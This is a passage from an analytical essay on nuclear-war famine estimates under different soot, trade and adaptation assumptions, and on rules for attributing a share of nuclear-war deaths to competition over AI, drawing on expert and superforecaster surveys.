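Adding these figures to direct deaths can also count the same people twice, because Xia and colleagues did not subtract those killed in the explosions from the population that needs food. In their 16 Tg case, China's food can support about 800 million of its 1.37 billion people. They count the other 570 million as famine deaths, even if the explosions had already killed some of them. In a country with severe famine, the famine figure therefore already includes most of the direct deaths.

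### The six cases

The table gives the results for the second year, assuming no international trade. The fourth column shows the results if farmers keep feeding crops to their animals, and the last column shows the results if people eat half of that feed instead.

| Soot | Weapons | Fall in calories from main crops and sea fish | Deaths if animals get all the feed | Deaths if people eat half of it |
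|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 7% | 409 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 23% | 1.25 billion | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 33% | 1.80 billion | 1.43 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 41% | 2.36 billion | 2.08 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 48% | 2.81 billion | 2.51 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 82% | 5.44 billion | 5.34 billion |

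The first five cases are wars between India and Pakistan. The sixth is the war between the United States and Russia, which also includes attacks on China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany. About 80% of the 6.7 billion people covered by the data die in the sixth case.

The often-quoted figure of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan comes from scenarios with 37 and 47 Tg of soot. The 47 Tg scenario involves 500 warheads, but SIPRI estimates that the two countries together have only 360. With 100 small weapons, the toll is about an eighth as high.

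More recent studies with other crop models support the estimated harvest losses. Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, found that calories from six simulated crops fell by 23% with 16 Tg of soot, 53% with 47 Tg and 85% with 150 Tg in the worst year. Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, estimated maize losses of 7% with about 5 Tg and 80% with about 150 Tg, according to PreventionWeb's *Simulating the unthinkable*.

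The maize study is not fully independent of the 2022 study, because Lili Xia and the climate modeller Charles Bardeen worked on both. But the size of the harvest loss from a given amount of soot in the stratosphere is now one of the less disputed parts of the calculation. How people would respond to the loss is much less certain.

### How much depends on trade

A complete halt in food trade would cause a famine even without a war. By the same formula, normal harvests in 2010 could have supported only 94.8% of the population without trade, leaving about 350 million people without food. The halt in trade therefore accounts for most of the 409 million deaths in the 5 Tg case. Japan's crops and fish catch fall by only 7% in that case, but 77 million of its 127 million people starve because the country depends on imports.

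The 255 million deaths in the last column are even more clearly a result of how food is distributed. If people ate half of the animal feed, the world would have 13.5% more food calories than in 2010, even after the loss of sunlight. The United States would have 71% more, but without trade none of the surplus could reach Japan or Saudi Arabia. Xu and colleagues also write that in many regions, 5 Tg would have a limited effect on how many people national supplies could support.

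Xia and colleagues calculated what would happen if countries shared all food equally instead:

- With 5 Tg, there would be enough for everyone without any other change.
- With 16 Tg, there would be enough if households cut their waste from 20% of their food to 10%.
- With 27 Tg, everyone could survive if households wasted nothing.
- With 47 Tg, there would be enough if households wasted nothing and people ate all the crops now fed to animals.

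The death toll with 47 Tg of soot could therefore be anywhere from zero to 2.8 billion from the same harvest. With 150 Tg, changes within each country reduce the toll much less. Eating half of the animal feed lowers it from 5.44 to 5.34 billion, and eating all the food households now waste lowers it further to 5.08 billion. A US-China war would probably produce much less than 150 Tg, so decisions about trade and feed could affect its toll more than the harvest loss.

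### What adaptation could achieve

Researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, argue that even 150 Tg of soot need not kill billions. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (2024), Rivers, Hinge and colleagues took the harvest losses from the 2022 study and searched for the best use of the remaining food, month by month, over ten years. The table shows the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month. Each row adds a measure to those above it. The published results do not cover every combination.

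| Measures with 150 Tg of soot | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | |
| Less waste, and less food used for fuel and animals | 29% | 52% |
| Governments save stored food and meat for the coldest years | 37% | |
| People's needs come before any animal feed or fuel | 51% | 69% |
| New and relocated foods | 68% | 109% |

In a world of 8 billion people, feeding 15% of the population would leave 6.8 billion without food, and feeding 68% would leave about 2.6 billion without it. With trade and every measure in place, there would be more than enough food for everyone.

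The last row includes five sources of food: cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, simple greenhouses, sugar made from plant fibre in converted paper mills, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. Without trade, each feeds another 2% to 6% of the population. Simpler measures therefore do more than the new foods, and they require little new technology. During the Second World War, several countries switched farmland from animals to staple crops and quickly introduced rationing, and in Britain the diets of the poorest people improved.

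Growing different crops may raise production by more than the roughly 50% that Rivers and colleagues expected in the coldest year. Blouin and colleagues found that it could double production with 150 Tg of soot if farmers switched much of their land to cold-tolerant crops such as rapeseed. With milder cooling, the best choice would be more rice and maize. Blouin and colleagues conclude that relocating crops could save billions of lives but would not prevent widespread famine after the largest wars.

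The post *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* notes that the estimate of 5 billion deaths depends on a complete halt in trade and limited adaptation. Vasco Grilo, a co-author of the ALLFED study, has separately argued for a much lower famine death rate. These are good reasons not to treat 5 billion as a forecast. A food supply of 109% is not a forecast either, because it would require governments and companies to do nearly everything right.

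The plan for farming seaweed requires about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times what factories made in 2016. Farmers would also need seeds for unfamiliar crops within months of the war, and relocated crops would take about ten months to affect the food supply. In Nigeria, where food stores are small, many people would starve before the new foods arrived. Rivers and colleagues also assume that governments spend between $30 million and $300 million on trials and plans before any war begins. That is very little for the number of lives at stake, but spending the money after the explosions could not make up for the lost time.

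### Whether trade would continue

Governments have restricted food exports after much smaller shocks. Rivers and colleagues cite bans during the rice crisis of 2007–2008, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Bans by a few large exporters could lead other countries to follow, because each ban makes food scarcer and more expensive elsewhere.

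In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025), Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues studied a partial breakdown of trade. They reduced each country's 2022 exports of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans by the same percentage as its harvest would fall. With 37 Tg of soot, most countries lost between 50% and 100% of their imports, mainly because the cooling damaged harvests most in the large exporting countries.

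The method probably overestimates how much food exporters would still sell. If a country that grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30 lost 30% of its harvest, the model would have it export 21 of the remaining 70 tonnes and keep 49 for its own people. A real government would be more likely to keep all 70. But the model also underestimates trade in one way, because it doesn't let countries find new trading partners.

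New trading partners could matter because the damage would be uneven. Xia and colleagues estimate that 16 Tg of soot would cut calories from the main crops and sea fish by 80% in Canada, 64% in Russia and 51% in the United States, but by only 3% in Brazil, while Argentina's would rise by 7%. Brazil and Argentina would still have food to sell, and countries that could no longer buy from North America would have a strong reason to offer them oil, machinery or fertiliser in return. This trade would depend as much on working ships, ports and banks as on the willingness to trade.

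### Hunger from broken infrastructure

Critics who think the 5 billion figure is too high mostly argue that people would adapt. But Xia and colleagues also left out several things that would make a famine worse. They did not account for shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damaged roads and ports, radioactive farmland, or the effect of stronger ultraviolet light on crops, and they assumed that irrigation water would never run short. Rivers and colleagues call their percentages an upper limit on survivors, because they left out failing power grids, economic collapse, hoarding, food riots and continued fighting.

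Modern farms depend on industry at almost every stage. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas or coal, tractors need diesel, and grain has to travel to cities. If a war destroyed refineries and fertiliser plants, harvests could fall even if no smoke blocked the sunlight. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* puts the possible loss at up to 40% of staple crops if trade and the supply of fertiliser, fuel and machinery broke down together.

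Jehn and colleagues compared the effects of soot with those of a worldwide loss of infrastructure, in which farmers run out of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Wheat yields typically fell about as much as with 37 Tg of soot. Most countries lost 25% to 50% of their food imports, a smaller share than with soot because the damage to harvests was more evenly spread.

Even if a US-China war did not disable industry everywhere, the high-altitude nuclear explosions that Delaney lists among China's options could cut off power across much of the United States. China might choose such an attack because it would kill few people directly, but many could starve if power and fuel supplies stayed broken through a growing season.

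Damage to industry would also make adaptation harder. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could feed itself without trade or any outdoor crops, a more extreme scenario than a nuclear winter is likely to cause. The country is a favourable case because of its large food reserves and wide range of industries. But in a war with China, many of the factories that would make the new foods might be in cities under attack. Neutral countries such as Brazil and Australia would have a better chance of carrying out the measures ALLFED proposes.

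### Famine after a war between the United States and China

In the results by country, China is much more vulnerable than the United States. These are the deaths Xia and colleagues calculated for a world without food trade in which livestock still get all their feed.

| Soot | China | United States | Japan | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 66 million | 0 | 77 million | 409 million |
| 16 Tg | 571 million | 31 million | 100 million | 1.25 billion |
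| 27 Tg | 823 million | 115 million | 108 million | 1.80 billion |
| 47 Tg | 1.12 billion | 241 million | 119 million | 2.81 billion |

With 16 Tg of soot, China accounts for nearly half of the world's deaths. The soot in these cases comes from a war between India and Pakistan, but soot in the stratosphere spreads around the world, so the results also apply roughly to soot from American and Chinese cities. The results do not include the effects of bombing on either country's farms.

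If people in China ate half of the animal feed, the country's food supply would fall by only 2% with 5 Tg of soot, and by the same formula nobody there would starve. With 16 Tg, the death toll would drop from 571 million to about 470 million.

The worked example for the National Academies' moderate exchange gave 0.4 to 4 teragrams of soot, or tens of teragrams if dense cities burned completely. The estimates below combine this range with different assumptions about trade and industry.

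| Soot | Trade and industry | Famine deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 Tg | Food trade and farm supplies mostly continue | Almost none from the change in climate |
| About 5 Tg | Trade and aid cover nine-tenths of each country's shortage | 25 to 40 million |
| Very little | China loses 20% to 40% of its harvest to shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and gets no imports | 160 to 470 million |
| About 5 Tg | All food trade stops | 255 to 409 million |
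| 16 Tg | All food trade stops | 0.9 to 1.25 billion |

In the first row, the global harvest would fall by roughly 0.6% if losses are proportional to the soot, which is less than the shortfalls of a few percent that sometimes occur in ordinary years. People near the fighting could still go hungry, but the change in climate would cause little of that hunger.

The death toll in the second row is a tenth of the toll without trade, because the formula makes deaths proportional to the remaining shortage. This estimate could be too low if high prices kept food from poor people in countries that had enough overall. In 2020, between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished even though the world produced more than enough food for everyone.

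The third row applies the formula to China's present population of about 1.4 billion and assumes no change in animal feed and no stored grain. If people ate half of the feed, that would roughly offset a 20% loss of the harvest, but a 40% loss would still leave about 350 million people without food. These deaths would not depend on soot, so rejecting nuclear winter is not a reason to set famine deaths to zero.

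In a limited war, tens of millions of famine deaths seem more plausible than a billion, because neutral exporters would still have food and strong reasons to sell it. The toll would reach a billion only if China's cities burned far more completely than under the middle assumptions and nearly all food trade stopped for more than a year. It could reach hundreds of millions with much less soot if the war destroyed China's fuel and fertiliser industries and other countries could not or would not deliver food to its ports.

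## How much of the toll should be charged to AI

The last part of the formula for expected deaths is *s*, the share of a war's deaths attributed to AI. It depends as much on the rule for dividing responsibility as on any fact about the war. Suppose competition over AI raises the chance of a nuclear war over some period from 4% to 5%, and the war would kill 300 million people. The expected toll is then 15 million deaths with that competition and 12 million without it. Depending on the rule, AI's share of the 15 million could be anywhere from none to all.

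### All the deaths or none

The crudest rule attributes every death to AI if AI was a proximate cause of the war, and none otherwise. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used such a rule for deaths from nuclear weapons, including those from a later nuclear winter. It counted nuclear weapons as a proximate cause if the deaths would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the weapons' substantial involvement in the year before. Forecasters could check this by imagining that the weapons had unexpectedly failed. If the event would still have been about as likely, the weapons were not a proximate cause.

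The same check works for AI in simple cases. In the earlier example of an American attack on a Chinese training site, suppose the training run had crashed a month before. The United States would have had no reason to attack, so AI was a proximate cause and all the deaths are charged to it. In the example of the blockade of Taiwan, suppose the navies' targeting software had failed on the day of the collision. Diplomats would have had two days to settle the matter, and whether AI was a proximate cause depends on how likely they were to succeed.

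The test works less well for a rivalry than for a software failure, because removing the rivalry means imagining that two governments lost interest in AI, which would change much else. The one-year limit is also too short for some routes to war. A ban on chip exports, for example, might sour relations for five years before fighting began.

A harder problem is that nobody can tell which wars AI caused. In the example with a 5% risk, one war in five would not have happened without AI, provided that AI never prevents a war. Someone who knew which wars those were would attribute all of their deaths to AI and none of the deaths in the other wars, which averages 20% across all the wars. In practice, a judge sees only one war and has to decide whether a one-in-five chance that AI caused it is enough to attribute its deaths to AI.

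Courts face the same difficulty with diseases. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a common legal standard under which an exposure counts as the cause only if it at least doubled the risk. The paper contrasts this standard with a 2011 UK Supreme Court case in which the claimant developed mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, after exposure both at work and from the general environment. Exposure at work had raised the risk by only about 18%, but the court held it fully responsible because it had "materially increased the risk".

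In the example, competition over AI raises the risk by 25%. AI would be responsible for none of the 15 million deaths under the doubling standard and all of them under the court's standard.

### The difference that AI makes

Epidemiologists usually avoid the all-or-nothing choice by comparing the risk with and without the exposure. The relative risk here is 5% divided by 4%, or 1.25. The attributable fraction, the share of the risk that would vanish without AI, is:

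**s = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk = 0.25 / 1.25 = 20%**

AI's share is 3 million of the 15 million expected deaths, or 20%. A relative risk of 1.25 is easy to misread as a 25% share because AI adds 25% to the risk without it, but that addition is 20% of the total risk with AI.

Researchers attribute deaths to heat and cold in the same way. *A unifying modelling approach for hierarchical distributed lag models* (2024) multiplies the attributable fraction for a day's temperature by the deaths recorded on that day. The arithmetic is just as simple for wars, but there are no records from a world without AI with which to estimate the lower risk.

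This rule's weakness is that the shares can add up to more than 100% when it is applied to several causes at once. In the figures Luo and colleagues use for lung cancer among workers, the risk was 0.12% for those who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those only exposed to asbestos and 4.51% for those with both exposures. Among workers with both, removing smoking would prevent 85% of the cancers and removing asbestos would prevent 79%. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 164% because most of the cancers needed both exposures, so removing either would have prevented them.

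Wars have many necessary causes. If a war needed both an AI race and decades of hostility over Taiwan, each is responsible for 100% of the deaths under this rule. The rule is suitable for estimating what ending the race would achieve, but it would be badly misleading in a chart meant to divide the deaths among their causes.

The rule can also give a real cause no share of the toll. Suppose a Chinese attack on American data centres and a collision in the Taiwan Strait happen on the same morning, and either alone would have started the war. Removing just one would not prevent the war, so each gets a share of zero, although the war had no other cause.

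### Dividing the deaths among joint causes

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the gains from cooperation, always produces shares that add up to the total. It takes the difference that each cause makes and averages it over every order in which the causes could have been added. The calculation needs the risk of war under every combination of causes. These invented figures extend the example:

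| | Without the Taiwan dispute | With the Taiwan dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI competition | 1% | 4% |
| With AI competition | 1.2% | 5% |

If AI competition comes first, it raises the risk from 1% to 1.2%, a difference of 0.2 points. If it comes after the Taiwan dispute, it raises the risk from 4% to 5%, a difference of 1 point. The average is:

(0.2 + 1) / 2 = 0.6 points

This calculation attributes 12% of the total 5% risk to AI, 68% (3.4 percentage points) to the Taiwan dispute, and the remaining 20% to everything else that could start a war. Using the attributable fraction instead, AI's share is 20% and Taiwan's is 76%, which add up to 116% with the same 20% for everything else.

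Luo and colleagues derive the same formula for two causes by a different route. They sort the patients into types, such as those who needed both exposures to fall ill and those for whom either was enough. If only one exposure mattered, it gets all the responsibility, and if both did, each gets half. Across all the patients with both exposures, the average share of responsibility is 51.8% for smoking, 45.6% for asbestos and 2.7% for other factors such as genes. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) reports almost the same split and presents it as a division between a tobacco company and an asbestos company.

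Under an equal split, two causes each get 50% of the toll, whether both were necessary for the war or either was sufficient on its own. The split is a convention about fairness, so no evidence about the war could show that it was right or wrong.

The shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the causes. If a war required both an AI race and the Taiwan dispute, AI's share is half of the deaths. If the analyst splits the dispute into two necessary causes, Chinese nationalism and an American promise to defend the island, AI's share drops to a third, even though nothing about the war or AI has changed. An analyst who wanted to minimize AI's share could keep adding necessary causes that readers would accept, such as the invention of nuclear weapons.

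A long list of causes also makes the calculation impractical. With ten causes, it requires estimating the risk of war under 1,024 combinations, most of them unlike anything in history. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes a method that needs fewer estimates because it adds the causes one at a time in a single order, but the shares then depend on that order. If the causes are added in historical order, the Taiwan dispute comes first and AI is assigned its full point, the same 20% as under the attributable fraction.

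Luo and colleagues assume that neither factor affects the other, and that nothing else distorts the comparison between people with and without each exposure. Smoking does not expose anyone to asbestos, but rivalry over AI chips may well worsen the dispute over Taiwan, and the same mistrust contributes to both the rivalry and the dispute. Even with perfect estimates of the four risks, it would be unclear how much of the Taiwan share to attribute to AI.

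### Which question each rule fits

The table applies the rules to the same war, with a risk of 5% and 300 million deaths.

| Rule | AI's share | Expected deaths | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximate cause, if AI must double the risk | 0% | 0 | Was this particular war probably AI's doing? |
| Proximate cause, if any material increase is enough | 100% | 15 million | Did AI contribute to this war at all? |
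| Attributable fraction | 20% | 3 million | How many fewer people would die, on average, without competition over AI? |
| Shapley value | 12% | 1.8 million | How can one divide a fixed total among all its causes? |

The organisers of a forecasting tournament need a proximate-cause rule because they eventually have to decide whether an event counts. A historian or an insurer who had to count every death exactly once might prefer the Shapley value. Governments need the attributable fraction to choose policies, and we need it to estimate the deaths that come from competition over AI. It gives a share of 1 to a war that AI alone brought about. The Shapley value would attribute only half the deaths to AI, even in a war over a Chinese training run, if the war also needed an older hostility between the two countries.

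### Deadlier wars as well as more of them

Competition over AI could also make a war deadlier. Suppose that it raises the risk from 4% to 5% and the death toll from 300 million to 360 million. Expected deaths rise from 12 million to 18 million, and the extra 6 million come from three sources:

| Source | Calculation | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| More wars, at the old death toll | 1% × 300 million | 3 million |
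| The old number of wars, but deadlier | 4% × 60 million | 2.4 million |
| Extra deaths in the extra wars | 1% × 60 million | 0.6 million |

AI's share of the 18 million is now a third. In general, if *p₀* and *D₀* are the risk and the death toll without AI, and *p₁* and *D₁* are the same quantities with it, then:

**s = 1 − (p₀ × D₀) / (p₁ × D₁)**

Calculating AI's share of the toll from the relative risk of war alone gives 20%, which leaves out much of AI's effect. Adding 17% for severity (60 million out of 360 million deaths) gives 37%, which is too high.

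The 0.6 million deaths in the last row result from the two effects combined, so removing either effect would prevent them. A policy that prevented the extra wars but left wars as deadly would save 3.6 million lives in expectation, and one that removed only the extra deadliness would save 3 million. Those savings add up to 6.6 million, which is more than the total harm. If two agencies each reported the savings from one policy, they would count the same 0.6 million lives twice.

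The formula also covers wars that AI made deadlier but not more likely. If a war over Taiwan would have happened without AI and killed 300 million people, but AI raised the toll to 360 million, AI's share of the deaths is a sixth.

### When the share is negative

If AI helps to verify treaties or filters out false alarms, it could make war less likely. Suppose the risk is 4% with AI and would be 5% without it. The relative risk is 0.8, and the share is:

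(0.8 − 1) / 0.8 = −25%

With 300 million deaths per war, the expected toll is 12 million, and it would be 3 million higher without AI. The share is −25% in this case but +20% in the opposite case because the formula divides by the risk with AI present. The share cannot exceed 100%, but it has no lower limit. If AI cut the risk of war to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, its share would be −300%.

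A reduction in one factor can also outweigh an increase in the other. If better tracking of hidden missiles raised the risk of war from 4% to 6% but reduced the toll of a war from 300 million to 180 million, expected deaths would fall from 12 million to 10.8 million. AI's share would be about −11%, even though it had made war 50% more likely.

These shares are net effects, and a small net effect can result from large opposing effects. Suppose AI prevents half of the wars that would otherwise happen, which lowers the risk from 4% to 2%, but also causes new wars with a probability of 3%. The total risk is then 5%, and the attributable fraction is 20%, as before. In this case AI would cause 60% of the wars that happen and 60% of the deaths, but giving up AI altogether would reduce deaths by only 20%, because it would also allow the wars that AI prevents. Keeping the uses of AI that prevent wars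 and stopping those that cause them would reduce deaths much more.

### A rough share from the nuclear survey

Nobody has measured how much AI changes the risk of nuclear war, but Williams and colleagues collected closely related estimates. In a second round of their 2024 survey, nuclear experts and superforecasters estimated how six general policies, including one on AI in nuclear command systems (NC3), would change their forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045.

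According to the appendix with the policies' full text, participants had to imagine that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would jointly develop a framework for assessing the risks of using an AI model in NC3. The framework would cover the model's error rate, transparency, alignment, autonomy and vulnerability to cyberattack, as well as the importance of its task. The five states would use it to define high-risk uses and agree to a moratorium on them, while less risky uses would remain allowed. They would also begin talks on AI-enabled cyberattacks against NC3. The framework and the moratorium would both have to be in place before January 2027.

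| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk with the policy, relative to the risk without this assumption | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Share of the risk removed | 20% | 7% |
| Middle half of the answers | 4% to 40% | 2% to 17% |
| Median fall in the risk, in percentage points | 0.5 | 0.04 |

If the policy removed all of AI's contribution to the risk and did nothing else, AI's share of the risk would be 20% based on the experts' median forecast and 7% based on the superforecasters'. Nobody in either group expected the policy to increase the risk, but 22% of the experts and 14% of the superforecasters expected it to have no effect.

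The last row of the table implies lower shares. A fall of 0.5 percentage points is 10% of the experts' median risk of 5%, and a fall of 0.04 points is 4% of the superforecasters' median of 1%. The two methods disagree because the medians can come from different people.

These shares are too low because the policy would leave much of the danger from AI in place. It doesn't cover conventional strikes that hit nuclear forces by mistake, tracking of submarines, or preventive attacks on data centres. It also doesn't bind India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel.

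On the other hand, the policy could reduce the risk in ways that have little to do with AI. Five rival governments would have to negotiate, share some information about their command systems and keep an agreement. If this cooperation alone would lower the risk by 10%, whatever the subject of the talks, then limiting AI would lower it by 1 − 0.8 / 0.9, or about 11%, instead of 20%.

The experts' other answers give some reason for this suspicion. They also gave a median of 0.8 to a policy under which every nuclear-armed state would review its own systems for false alarms, malfunctions and human error, and a slightly better 0.75 to a crisis communications network. An expert who thinks almost any serious cooperation cuts the risk by about a fifth may have had no particular view about AI. The reviews might also find the same faulty warning software that the AI policy would prohibit, in which case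 the effects of the two policies would partly overlap.

The median expert's separate reductions for the six policies add up to 94%, but the median reduction for all six together was 50%. Multiplying the six ratios, which allows for each policy acting on a smaller remaining risk, would still leave 35% of the original risk rather than 50%. As in the lung cancer example, several changes would each prevent some of the same disasters. The superforecasters' answers do not show the same overlap. Their six ratios multiply to 64%, and they expected all six together to leave 58% of the risk.

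The experts attributed only about a third of the nuclear risk to conflict between Russia and NATO or between the United States and China. A policy for five great powers that affected only that third would have to remove 60% of it to lower the total risk by 20%, as the experts estimated. To match the superforecasters' 7%, it would have to remove only about 21% of that third, which is easier to believe. Some experts may have expected other nuclear states to follow the great powers' example, but the 60% is another sign that their 20% includes more than the effect of AI on great powers.

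It seems fair, on this evidence, to attribute 5% to 20% of nuclear catastrophes between great powers to the use of AI in NC3. Because the question was about wars that kill more than 10 million people, the answers are no guide to AI's share of a conventional war, or to whether AI would make a nuclear war deadlier. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to work out which policies save the most lives for the money, since most of the benefit may come from preventing rarer and much larger wars.

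### A rough share from the Taiwan route

The same survey allows a calculation for a war that begins with the rivalry itself. The experts gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. Their forecast of nuclear catastrophe is 11.5% with an invasion, 2.3 times their overall forecast, and, as calculated earlier, about 2.8% without one.

Suppose that rivalry over AI accounts for 5 of the 25 percentage points, so that the chance of an invasion would otherwise be 20%. None of the surveys measured this number, and it is only an assumption. Without the rivalry, 5% of all possible futures would change from an invasion to no invasion, and in each of them the risk of catastrophe would fall by about 8.7 percentage points:

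0.05 × 8.7 = 0.43 percentage points

That is about 9% of the original 5%. In general, if *q* is the chance of an invasion, *a* the part of it that comes from AI, and *m* the multiplier for the forecast:

**s = a × (m − 1) / (1 − q)**

With the superforecasters' figures, a 19% chance of an invasion and a multiplier of 1.9, the same 5 points give about 6%.

AI accounts for a fifth of the invasions, and 57.5% of nuclear catastrophes happen in futures with an invasion. Multiplying these figures would attribute 11.5% of nuclear catastrophes to AI, but that is too high because some of those futures would have ended in catastrophe even without an invasion.

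The 9% share is probably much too high as well, because the 2.3 multiplier is not purely an effect of the invasion. If only half of the 8.7-point difference is a real effect, the share falls to about 4%.

A different calculation gives an even lower number. The experts thought the United States and China would be the main cause of only 10% to 15% of nuclear catastrophes. Even if all of those began with an invasion of Taiwan, and a fifth of the invasions were due to AI, AI's share would be 2% to 3%. It would reach 9% only if an invasion often led to a nuclear catastrophe between other countries, for example because Russia or North Korea took advantage of a distracted America.

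The smaller result, two or three per cent of all nuclear catastrophes, is a larger share of the wars that matter most here. It equals roughly 7% to 9% of nuclear catastrophes between great powers, and up to a fifth of those between the United States and China.

The result is proportional to the assumed 5 points, so if AI accounted for only 1 point, the 9% would fall below 2%. AI's contribution could also be negative, if America's interest in Taiwan's chip factories deters Beijing. A reader who doubts that AI has much influence on Chinese plans for Taiwan therefore has more reason to question the 5 points than the rest of the calculation.

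### Competition over AI as a risk factor

All these shares compare the present world with one "without AI", but that could mean several different worlds. The philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, from *The Precipice* (2020), helps distinguish them. A risk factor raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself, and great-power war is one of Ord's main examples. Competition over AI is in turn a risk factor for great-power war.

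Ord measures a factor's contribution by comparing the total risk at the factor's present level with the risk at its lowest level. For competition over AI and the risk of war:

**contribution = P(war at the present level of competition) − P(war at the lowest level)**

Competition can be at its lowest level even in a world with advanced AI. Suppose the risk of war is 5% now, 4% if nobody had developed advanced AI, and 3.8% if the great powers had developed it without racing and used it to monitor treaties. The technology then accounts for 20% of the current risk, and competition over it accounts for 24%. A government that considered only the technology's share would underestimate how much it could reduce the risk by cooperating with its rivals.

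Ord also considers how much higher the risk would be if a factor rose to its highest level. If an all-out race would raise the risk from 5% to 8%, competition could add 3 points to the 1.2 it has already added. The share *s* measures only what the factor contributes at the level assumed in the forecast, so an estimate based on today's rivalry is little help in judging the value of preventing a worse one.

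Competition over AI, mistrust between governments and poor communication in a crisis are risk factors that could all contribute to the same nuclear war, so their contributions can add up to more than 100%. By contrast, the chances that nuclear weapons, an engineered virus or an asteroid will be the main cause of the next great catastrophe can't add up to more than 100%, because only one of them can be the main cause.

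### Counting the same war twice

The same problem arises when someone adds forecasts of nuclear risk and AI risk. In the 2022 tournament, the median nuclear expert gave an 8% chance that, by 2100, nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe on that scale by 2100, assuming rapid progress in AI. The two add up to 18%, which is more than the 15% chance the 2026 panel gave for such a catastrophe from any cause, including pandemics.

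The forecasts come from different people and different years, so they need not fit together exactly. But the sum would be wrong even if one person had made both forecasts, because a nuclear war that AI caused could belong to both. The correct total is:

**P(AI or nuclear) = P(AI) + P(nuclear) − P(both)**

If 3 of the 8 percentage points of nuclear risk came from wars that AI caused, the total would be 15% instead of 18%. Neither survey measured the overlap. The nuclear question covered any incident involving nuclear weapons, whatever its cause. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the tournament, forecasters listed the effect of transformative AI on nuclear risk among their uncertainties. So at least some of them had AI in mind when they answered, and adding a separate allowance for AI would count that part of the risk twice.

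Double counting can also happen within a single estimate. Kempkey and colleagues, who studied how smaller wars could draw in great powers, warn that the spread of AI capabilities drives several of the routes they describe. An analyst who estimates each route separately and adds the results may count the effect of that spread more than once. Kempkey and colleagues note that adding separate estimates could also understate the risk, because some routes reinforce one another. They list other shared causes, including faster decisions, disinformation and the great powers' perceptions of threat, but do not try to calculate which error is larger.

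The two estimates from the nuclear survey need the same care when combined. If limiting AI in NC3 would remove 20% of the risk and ending the AI rivalry over Taiwan would remove 9% of the rest, together they would remove 1 − 0.8 × 0.91, or about 27%. The true figure could be lower, because an invasion of Taiwan is one of the times when faulty warning software would be most dangerous. Some catastrophes would require both the invasion and the faulty software, so preventing either would prevent them.

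The simplest way to avoid double counting in a table of expected deaths is to give each war only one row. Suppose an analyst lists nuclear war with a probability of 5% and 300 million deaths, then adds a row for nuclear wars caused by AI, with a probability of 1% and the same toll. The total comes to 18 million expected deaths, but the forecasts support only 15 million, because the 5% already includes the wars caused by AI, which account for 20% of it.

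## A worked estimate of expected deaths

### Grilo's famine estimate

In 2023 Vasco Grilo, who co-wrote the ALLFED study of food after a nuclear war, estimated how many people would starve before 2050 because nuclear war had cooled the climate. He left out deaths from the explosions and from hunger caused by wrecked ports, power grids and factories. Several of his inputs come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts.

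| Step | Value | How he got it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one nuclear attack before 2050 | 32% | Metaculus |
| It grows into a large war | 10.3% | Curve fitted to two Metaculus forecasts |
| Large war before 2050 | 3.3% | 32% × 10.3% |
| Detonations in a large war | 2,090 | Average of the same curve |
| Share of them on cities | 21.5% | Metaculus |
| Soot per city detonation | 0.0491 Tg | 189 kilotons × 0.00026 Tg per kiloton |
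| Soot in the stratosphere | 22.1 Tg | 2,090 × 21.5% × 0.0491 |
| Share of humanity that starves | 4.43% | Adapted from Xia and colleagues |
| Famine deaths in a large war | 392 million | 4.43% of 8.86 billion people |
| Expected famine deaths before 2050 | 12.9 million | 3.3% × 392 million |
| Expected famine deaths a year | 496,000 | 12.9 million / 26 years |

The multiplication is correct, and the first probability is reasonable. Nuclear attacks occurred in one year out of 79, and that rate gives a 28% chance over 26 years, close to the 32% from Metaculus. The share of detonations on cities is near the 20% in the National Academies' large exchange, but less than half of the 45% in their scenario for the United States and China.

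The soot per megaton is much less certain. After adjusting both sources to the same amount of fuel, Grilo calculated 0.03 Tg from the Los Alamos simulations and 2.15 Tg from the work of Toon and colleagues, a 68-fold difference. He used the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is 0.26 Tg. That is only a quarter below the 0.34 Tg per megaton in Xia and colleagues' largest war, so his estimate of smoke is not as low as it may appear.

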